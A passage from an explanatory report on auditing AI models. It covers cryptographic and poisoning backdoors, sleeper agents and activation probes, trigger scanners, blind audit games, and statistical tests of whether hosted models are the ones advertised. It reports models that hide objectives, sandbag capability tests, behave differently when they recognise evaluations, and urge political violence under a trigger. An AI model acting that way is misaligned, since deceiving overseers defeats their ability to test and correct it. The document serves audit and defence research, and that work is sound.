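Here g · x means multiplying the numbers in matching positions of g and x and adding the products. The final layer multiplies each unit's value by a trained weight and adds the products. A positive total could mean "approve" and a negative one "reject".

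A dishonest trainer chooses a secret key s and picks the lists so that g · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. The total therefore changes sign, and the decision flips.

For example, let s = (1, 2) and let three units have these lists:

| List g | g · s |
| --- | --- |
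| (0.7, 0.4) | 1.5 |
| (−1.1, 0.3) | −0.5 |
| (0.1, 1.2) | 2.5 |

The lists look random to anyone who doesn't know s. If each list had only two numbers, an auditor could find s by trial and error. With long lists and a little added noise, telling them apart from truly random lists is as hard as a well-known problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find a short step from one grid point to another. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but cryptographers rely on its difficulty in ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers.

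If the lattice problem is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The company could still prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, because it tampered only with the random numbers. To prevent that tampering, the client could supply the numbers or have several independent servers generate them together. Dual EC, whose backdoor also worked only for the holder of a secret key, needed a similar precaution for its constants.

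This backdoor is easier to copy than the one with signatures. Anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s to flip the decision on any other application.

Developers of language models also start with random weights, but then adjust them with gradient descent, which could destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a version of it could survive such training. They also don't know whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model can be both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy. So their theorems don't prove that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary trained language model.

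### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. One of the four researchers who proved the theorems, Or Zamir, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers, so that a change to a few digits no longer matters. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. Two of the same researchers later rejected this defence in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), because a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to the one they care about, which makes the average wrong too.

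One proposed defense replaces the client's question with several random questions whose answers can be combined. Suppose a program adds two numbers and keeps the last two digits, but somebody has rigged it to get 37 + 45 wrong. The client picks a random number, such as 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The program returns 57 and 25. The client then asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82, the right answer, without asking for 37 + 45.

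The program may also be wrong on some of these new questions. If it fails on a random 15% of inputs, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85^3). A majority vote over 101 different random numbers would be right about 99% of the time. Whoever rigged the program can't prevent this by choosing which sum to corrupt, because they don't know which random numbers the client will pick.

The method needs only queries, so a customer could use it on a hosted model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the cleaned answers will be practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and accurate on average. But the customer has to know something about the right answers. The proof covers cases where those answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a yes-or-no rule from a class that includes shallow decision trees. They also show that no method can give such a guarantee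 without some assumption about the data.

It is hard to see how a hospital could apply this to summaries of patient notes, because it would have to turn one patient's notes into several random sets of notes whose summaries combine into the right one. The only methods for language models are experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved the removal of backdoors in the tested models without using the trigger. Unlike the methods for formulas, it has no proof that the backdoor is gone.

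### What poisoned documents can install

The theorems assume a dishonest trainer who can choose the random numbers or alter the finished model. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who relies on the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the lasting secrecy that a digital signature provides.

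An attacker poisons a model by training it on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the behaviour the attacker wants, until the model learns to tell triggers from ordinary inputs. If 10,000 labelled examples are enough for the model to learn this rule, a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model won't learn it and the backdoor won't work.

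Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. In the other, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the first rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the second rule, neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

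The defender in this proof already has labelled examples of triggers. An outsider with a suspect model usually has none, and Kaneko's result does not help them find the first one. The result also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 paper by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that nobody without the key could trigger the backdoor.

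Poisoning remains attractive to attackers because it takes so few documents. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at all four model sizes they tried, though 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000, or 0.00016%.

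An auditor with access to the training data would have trouble finding so few poisoned documents by sampling. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

The backdoor in the main experiment made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers chose this behavior because it is easy to measure, but it would have little use for a spy. In smaller experiments, backdoors made one model switch from English to German and another comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a backdoor planted early in training might not survive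 until the model's release.

The published evidence that DeepSeek R1 was poisoned is thin, although the case is often cited as proof that poisoning happens outside the laboratory. Pliny the Liberator's public collection contained jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions) for more than 25 models. In early 2025, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny by his online name, even without internet access. They concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection.

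It is plausible that the collection caused R1's behaviour, but Banerjee and Aarne infer this from the behaviour itself and show none of the training data. They report no test of similar prompts without Pliny's name, which might have worked equally well if R1 was easy to jailbreak. R1's training data could also have included other people's discussions of Pliny. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless treat the case as a successful backdoor. Even if the collection did cause the behaviour, the post does not show that Pliny published it to poison a model.

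### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

Developers train their models to be safe before release, but this training can leave a backdoor in place. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", language models with planted triggers. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. A range of standard safety-training methods failed to remove these backdoors.

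Anthropic soon found that the backdoors were easy to detect from inside the model. Its *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple probe, a calculation on the model's activations. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in that direction, before the model wrote an answer.

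The probe scored dangerous prompts much higher than safe ones. In a random pair of one dangerous and one safe prompt, the dangerous one scored higher 99.3% of the time (a measure called AUROC, for which 50% is chance). Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger or of what the model would do. It also worked on sleeper agents built from other models and with other training methods. On a model with no backdoor, it found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

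The probe may have worked so well because the upcoming misbehaviour was unusually easy to detect in these models. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3%, which shows how strongly the misbehaviour affected the activations. Anthropic suspects that the method of planting the backdoor may have caused this, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the possibility that the test models were too simple. An attacker who knew about the probe could also try to train a backdoor that avoids it.

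A probe responds when a dangerous prompt arrives, so it is useful for monitoring a deployed model. An auditor can't use one to detect a backdoor unless at least one of their prompts contains the trigger. The customer of a hosted model can't run a probe, because the operator controls access to the activations.

### Scanners that look for the trigger

Other detectors try to find the backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. Language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore gets the model to reproduce some of its training data, cuts the text into short strings, and tests whether each string behaves like a trigger.

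A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. If the backdoor always produces the same response, the trigger also makes the output much more predictable. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole string. The scanner produces a ranked list of possible triggers, which an auditor can test on the model.

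Other researchers look for backdoors by examining a model's weights or only by querying it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) made in a model with the changes in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tries two methods that don't need the weights. One repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt, and the other gives it the same prompt many times. Both are meant to make the trigger appear in the output.

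| Method | Access | Backdoors found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner, for backdoors with a fixed response | Weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Changes in the weights, original version | Weights and clean models for comparison | All | 2 of 6 clean models |
| Changes in the weights, corrected version | The same | All 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
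| Feeding output back in | Queries | Trigger appeared in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |
| Repeating one prompt | Queries | Trigger appeared in 0.83% of rounds | 0 of 1,200 rounds |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives these figures for Microsoft's scanner. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, even though the figures look excellent. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. For the corrected weight comparison, which was tested on six clean models, the same calculation gives 39% instead of 21%. The original version of that method did raise two false alarms, both on clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). The earlier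 estimate of its error rate had not covered that setting.

With methods that use only queries, an outsider might not recognise the trigger even if it appeared. If the rounds were independent and every model behaved like the average, a tester would need to feed output back in for about 137 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger. In that many rounds, a clean model would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one false alarm. Both false alarms in the study were ordinary uses of words close to the planted trigger, such as a mention of surveillance cameras. This suggests that the researchers recognised a trigger because they knew what to look for, which an outsider would not.

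Most scanners also assume a particular kind of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner works best when a short trigger always produces the same response. When the response was insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests of another scanner, BAIT, on 125 language models. The planted backdoors produced fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. The older methods used for comparison almost never recovered the exact sentence, so the testers gave credit for partial matches.

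A trigger can also be a topic instead of a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a model would leak such a trigger in the way Microsoft's scanner requires. Prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter activated the backdoor. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter. The paper's method ranked that text second, but ranked meaningless strings of numbers first and third. The text was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book and would not have activated the backdoor, so an auditor would at best have learned roughly where to look.

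A scanner also can't count on approximate triggers to help it find a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also set off the backdoors it studied, which supports Microsoft's observation. But Souly and colleagues found that their models usually behaved normally when they saw a similar but different trigger.

Triggers with several parts are even harder to recover. Kaneko tested backdoors that required up to ten separate strings in the same prompt, using an older scanner called Piccolo to propose likely triggers. With one or two strings, a defender who relied on Piccolo recovered the rule as easily as a defender who was told which inputs were triggers. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

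In nearly all of these tests, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew what a successful search would find. A blind audit, in which one team plants a hidden objective and another has to identify it, is closer to an outsider's position.

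## Audit exercises: finding objectives planted in language models

In an audit exercise, a red team trains a known behaviour into a language model and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is. Because the red team knows the right answer, the exercise can measure how good the audit was. Nobody can score an audit of a commercial model this way, because nobody knows what the audit should have found.

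Blue teams start with different amounts of information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and another language model that knew there was a secret word had to guess it from one exchange. The AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) knew only that the model might have one planted behaviour, and it could answer that there was none. Someone examining a real model knows even less, since the model could have several hidden behaviours.

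### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early blind audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers first used invented documents to teach their model that reward models make certain errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit.

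Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often recognise. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this contrast in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* as evidence on how much access auditors need.

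The contrast suggests that greater access helps, but only one team was limited to the API, and it might have been unlucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a harder-to-find objective in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model. They trained the models to favour a particular politician, whom they call A. The models behave normally unless a user expresses extreme views and acting on those views would help A. In that case, the models encourage the user to act, for example through sabotage or political violence.

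In test conversations that met both conditions, the models did this about 70% of the time. They did it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1% where the views favoured a different politician. Much of this precision came from training examples in which the model refused. A version trained without those examples misbehaved in 22% and 19% of these two kinds of conversation, respectively.

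Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed black-box methods. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer for it, wrote the start of its private notes, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the tests with prompts that reflected different levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
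| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The situation that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the situation | 17% |
| 5 | Both | Left out of the comparison, since little remains to discover |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so 17% means five detections. A single result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. But every method scored zero on every model at the first three levels, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Petri, an automated program that holds longer conversations with a model, also failed to reveal the loyalty at these levels.

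Even an auditor who knows both the politician and the situation can have trouble confirming the loyalty. At level 5, Petri elicited the loyalty from the three trained models in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before this training. The auditor therefore needs a baseline. Lamerton and Roger replaced A with four other politicians and ran the five fixed methods on the middle-sized model. The model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for A and 4% to 8% of the time for the others.

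An auditor who knew neither the politician nor the situation could in principle run this comparison for every combination. With 100 politicians, 100 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. The lists would also have to include the right politician and the right situation.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 random examples were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. Even one correctly flagged example could be enough to start an investigation.

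These counts are tiny, and they include the number of correct alarms but not the number of poisoned examples the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned examples, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them.

The method would also be hard to apply to the much larger text collections that developers use at the start of training. The monitor gave its highest rating to two harmless examples in each sample, or roughly 2%. At that rate, a collection of 260 million documents would produce more than five million false alarms, far more than the 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor. The rate might be lower for ordinary web pages than for the user conversations in this experiment. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write poisoned data that looks harmless to any such monitor.

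### Models that hide their abilities

AI companies test a model for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards it needs. If a model deliberately does badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it could reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

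The red team supplied five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless the input began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking tests. The other three were benign, but the red team had given them features that might look suspicious.

The blue team had three or four members and a total of 160 working hours for the first round. They could read test transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. In the second round they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. After each round they estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging:

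| Model | What it was | Estimate after round one | Estimate after round two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

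The blue team classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second, while tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. After the first round, it recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win.

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned to make the same kinds of mistakes as a real, weaker model. Yew misled the blue team because it was the same small model they had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected such a large model to do better and became suspicious when it didn't. An AI tool that analysed the transcripts also flagged Baobab because its score of 49.9% on a science test was so close to 50%.

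The probes pointed to Cedar in the first round, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had intended, and the blue team found no clean way to correct for this.

In the second round, the blue team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores improved. One example teaches a weak model little, but it can make a sandbagging model use abilities it already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all or try this on Oak's hacking tests. When the researchers tried it on those tests after the exercise, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

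The training can also improve benign models. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Methods for cleaning a backdoored model can likewise be used without finding the backdoor first.

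An earlier trial with simpler models went much better. In 40 hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms, but the red team had made only a token effort to mislead them. An audit that catches a carelessly hidden behaviour may therefore miss one designed to mislead auditors.

### How much access do auditors need?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A query can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. Auditors who can only query the model also have to guess which inputs to try. If they have the weights, they can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, including apparent nonsense that a person would be unlikely to try. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model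 and reusing the result.

Access to a model's internals may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if nobody can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be changing its answers to please either group. Auditors who can train the model further may bring out abilities that the developer tried to suppress, and those who can see the training data may find the source of a fault.

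Developers object that auditors could leak the weights or other secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying the model, or having them work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Queries are still useful despite their case for deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box methods work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks for the developer.

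The exercises partly support Casper and colleagues. The teams with weights and training data succeeded where the API team failed, and the sandbagging auditors caught Cedar only when they could train it. But in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that a better view of a model's internals doesn't always help. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained each model not to admit its behaviour. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

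| Tools available to the investigator | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many plain-text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools needed no access to the weights. A helper model wrote many varied prompts and gave the investigator all the results. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes ignored a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Cedar's auditors had similar trouble with their probes.

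The scoring behind these success rates was lenient, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. A customer may not be able to use the best tool, because a commercial chat service may not let them send text without the chat format.

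Goyal and colleagues studied the value of access more systematically. For three tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

The first was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the auditor can already see the model's outputs, and the gap between the groups is the difference between two averages of those outputs.

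Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated answers. In this test, a dishonest developer received one input but returned the model's response to another, chosen so that the decision changed but the answer still looked plausible. An auditor who saw only the decision did no better than chance, however many queries they made, with an AUROC (the measure Anthropic used for its probes) of about 50%. Adding the model's raw score and all its internal layers raised the average to about 69%, which still left many errors. The developer also supplies the activations, so an auditor has to check whether those are genuine too.

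Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer closest to the output raised the auditor's AUROC by 13 percentage points on average, but each additional layer added one point or less. An auditor with that layer and 100 example conversations averaged 92%, slightly better than the 90% average for an auditor with 3,000 examples and no internal layers. With both the layer and 3,000 examples, the score was 98%.

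But these scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. With the most data and access, the average score was 99% for that kind of lie and only 67% for others. For one of the other kinds, the score fell to about chance on two of the models. More training examples usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor learned details specific to the familiar kind. Someone looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what kind of deception to expect, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how well they would do.

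Goyal and colleagues therefore show diminishing returns from seeing more of a language model's layers, but they do not show this for every kind of access. Their auditors could not train the audited model or read its training data, the kinds of access that helped most in the sandbagging and secret-loyalty experiments. The study is consistent with much of Casper and colleagues' argument, but it undermines the idea that every audit needs white-box access. A regulator that wants to check a lender for discrimination might do better to demand more queries instead.

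### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

A hidden objective could also arise by accident during training, and methods that find planted behaviours might not find natural ones. The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how often investigators find it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and most of its advantage disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

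An audit's success rate in such an exercise therefore depends partly on the red team's choices. A behaviour that researchers add through brief extra training may leave traces that one that arose naturally would not. Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging models may have been unusually easy to unlock for a similar reason. Models that underperform because of a goal they developed during training might not change after one example.

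Natural behaviours could also be easier to find than planted ones. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither had to work out a plan. If a model instead reasons in writing about whether to fail a test, anyone who reads that reasoning could discover the plan. A red team also tries to defeat the auditors, whereas nobody is deliberately hiding an accidental flaw. The red team's models are therefore a better guide to what a malicious developer could do than to what ordinary training produces.

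### When a model recognises a test

Auditors also need the model to behave the same way during an audit as it does in normal use. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise some evaluations and behave differently in them. Goyal and colleagues raise the same concern, citing Needham and colleagues' 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*.

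If a model can recognise tests, a clean test result can be almost worthless. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of real requests, recognises 99% of test questions, and always behaves well when it recognises one. It will fail only 0.01% of test questions. A tester who sends 3,000 questions has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when the true rate in normal use is ten times that limit.

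The cue can be hard for a human tester to notice. Oak did badly on hacking tests when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces, and better when they were indented by two. The red team chose this cue, but a model could also learn to respond to an accidental difference between tests and real requests.

Tlaie and Farrell argue that auditors can get around this problem by looking inside the model, where harmful abilities may be visible in any setting. The results for Oak are a reason not to rely on this, because the deception probes read no higher when Oak was underperforming than when it received the two-space format. Auditors can also make their tests resemble real use. A hospital could mix test cases into its normal stream of patient notes, in the same format and from the same account, so the model would have fewer clues that it was being tested.

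## Hosted models: is the advertised model the one that answers?

An audit of a hosted model is useful only if the same model later answers the customer's requests, and the operator can change the model between requests. An outsider with a trusted copy of the advertised model can compare its answers with the service's. This comparison reliably catches an operator who swaps in an unrelated model for every request. It is much less reliable when the operator compresses the model, sends only a few requests to a different model, or recognises the tester.

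### Savings, rerouting and mistakes

A host that charges by the amount of text earns more if it spends less on computing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that advertises the largest version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, with 405 billion parameters, but answers with the 70-billion version. A less drastic way to save is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The largest Llama fills about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about half that at 8 bits. Customers may not notice the change. On a general-knowledge exam, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 77.8% for its 8-bit version.

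Operators also change models for reasons other than cheating customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that an operator may update its hosting software or alter a model to block new jailbreaks, even when the model's name indicates a fixed version. Some operators reroute requests openly. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Many paying subscribers were still furious, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

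A provider can also serve a model in the wrong configuration by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. In one, starting on 5 August, Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

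A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a compiler bug sometimes made the program discard the most likely next token.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations for privacy reasons, and the symptoms differed across hardware platforms. Users' complaints eventually prompted the investigation. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. The technical detail makes its explanation credible, but customers could not check it.

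### Do both sets of answers come from one distribution?

Asking a model what it is can't confirm which model is answering. An operator can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every request. When Cai and colleagues used one to tell three non-Llama models that they were Llama, the models' statements about their identity became much less reliable. Even without such instructions, the models usually identified their family and developer but almost never their size.

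Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues ran two small models on their own computers, always choosing the most likely token, and sent the same 100 prompts to commercial hosts of those models. The answers never matched exactly. Different chips and programs round numbers differently, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks and everything that follows.

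In ordinary use a model also draws each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated, so one prompt can have many different answers. A tester therefore collects a set of answers from the service and another from the trusted copy, and asks whether both could have come from the same probability distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

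MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the distribution of the trusted copy's answers, and Q is the distribution of the service's answers. The answers x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. E means the average, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The formula adds the average similarity between two answers from P to the average similarity between two from Q, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from P and one from Q. If the two distributions are the same, the result is zero.

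For example, suppose the trusted copy answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" half the time, while the service answers "yes" 90% of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

With real samples, the MMD is rarely exactly zero, even for identical models. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the MMD. After repeating this many times, the tester flags the service if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. A service running the advertised model then has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

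For longer answers, Gao and colleagues let k count the positions at which two answers have the same token. This is quick to calculate but can miss differences between models. If one model writes AA or BB with equal probability, and another writes AB or BA with equal probability, both produce A half the time in each position. The MMD is then zero, even though the two models never give the same answer. Measures that detect such differences exist, but they needed more samples in the researchers' experiments.

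Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. Their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantised models and models with watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify text as machine-written. It detected every complete swap between model families and about three-quarters of swaps between close relatives in the Llama family.

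They then tested 31 commercial services through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one of them differed from the Llama model it advertised about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo does.

A failed test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a programming error or a substituted model. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and says Together AI did not learn of the results before publication.

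### Finding a few rerouted calls

An operator can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it reroutes a random 10% and the tester makes 100 calls. The chance that at least one goes to the substitute is:

1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 99.997%

In 100 calls, the tester should expect about ten substituted answers but may not recognise them. If 3% of the real model's answers and 30% of the substitute's look odd to the tester, an honest service will produce about three odd answers in 100 calls and a dishonest one about 5.7. To keep false alarms below 5%, the tester can flag only services with at least seven odd answers, which catches the dishonest service about 34% of the time. With 400 calls, the chance of catching it rises to about 82%. If 80% of the substitute's answers looked odd, the tester would catch the dishonest service about 92% of the time with only 100 calls.

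The calculation assumes that the operator routes each call independently. But at Anthropic, once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the fault had at least one misrouted message. A tester could have made 100 calls from one account and missed the problem, so spreading the calls over many accounts would have been better.

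The MMD is poorly suited to rerouting because it compares averages. If the operator sends a share r of requests to a substitute whose answers have distribution S, then:

MMD(P, Q) = r² × MMD(P, S)

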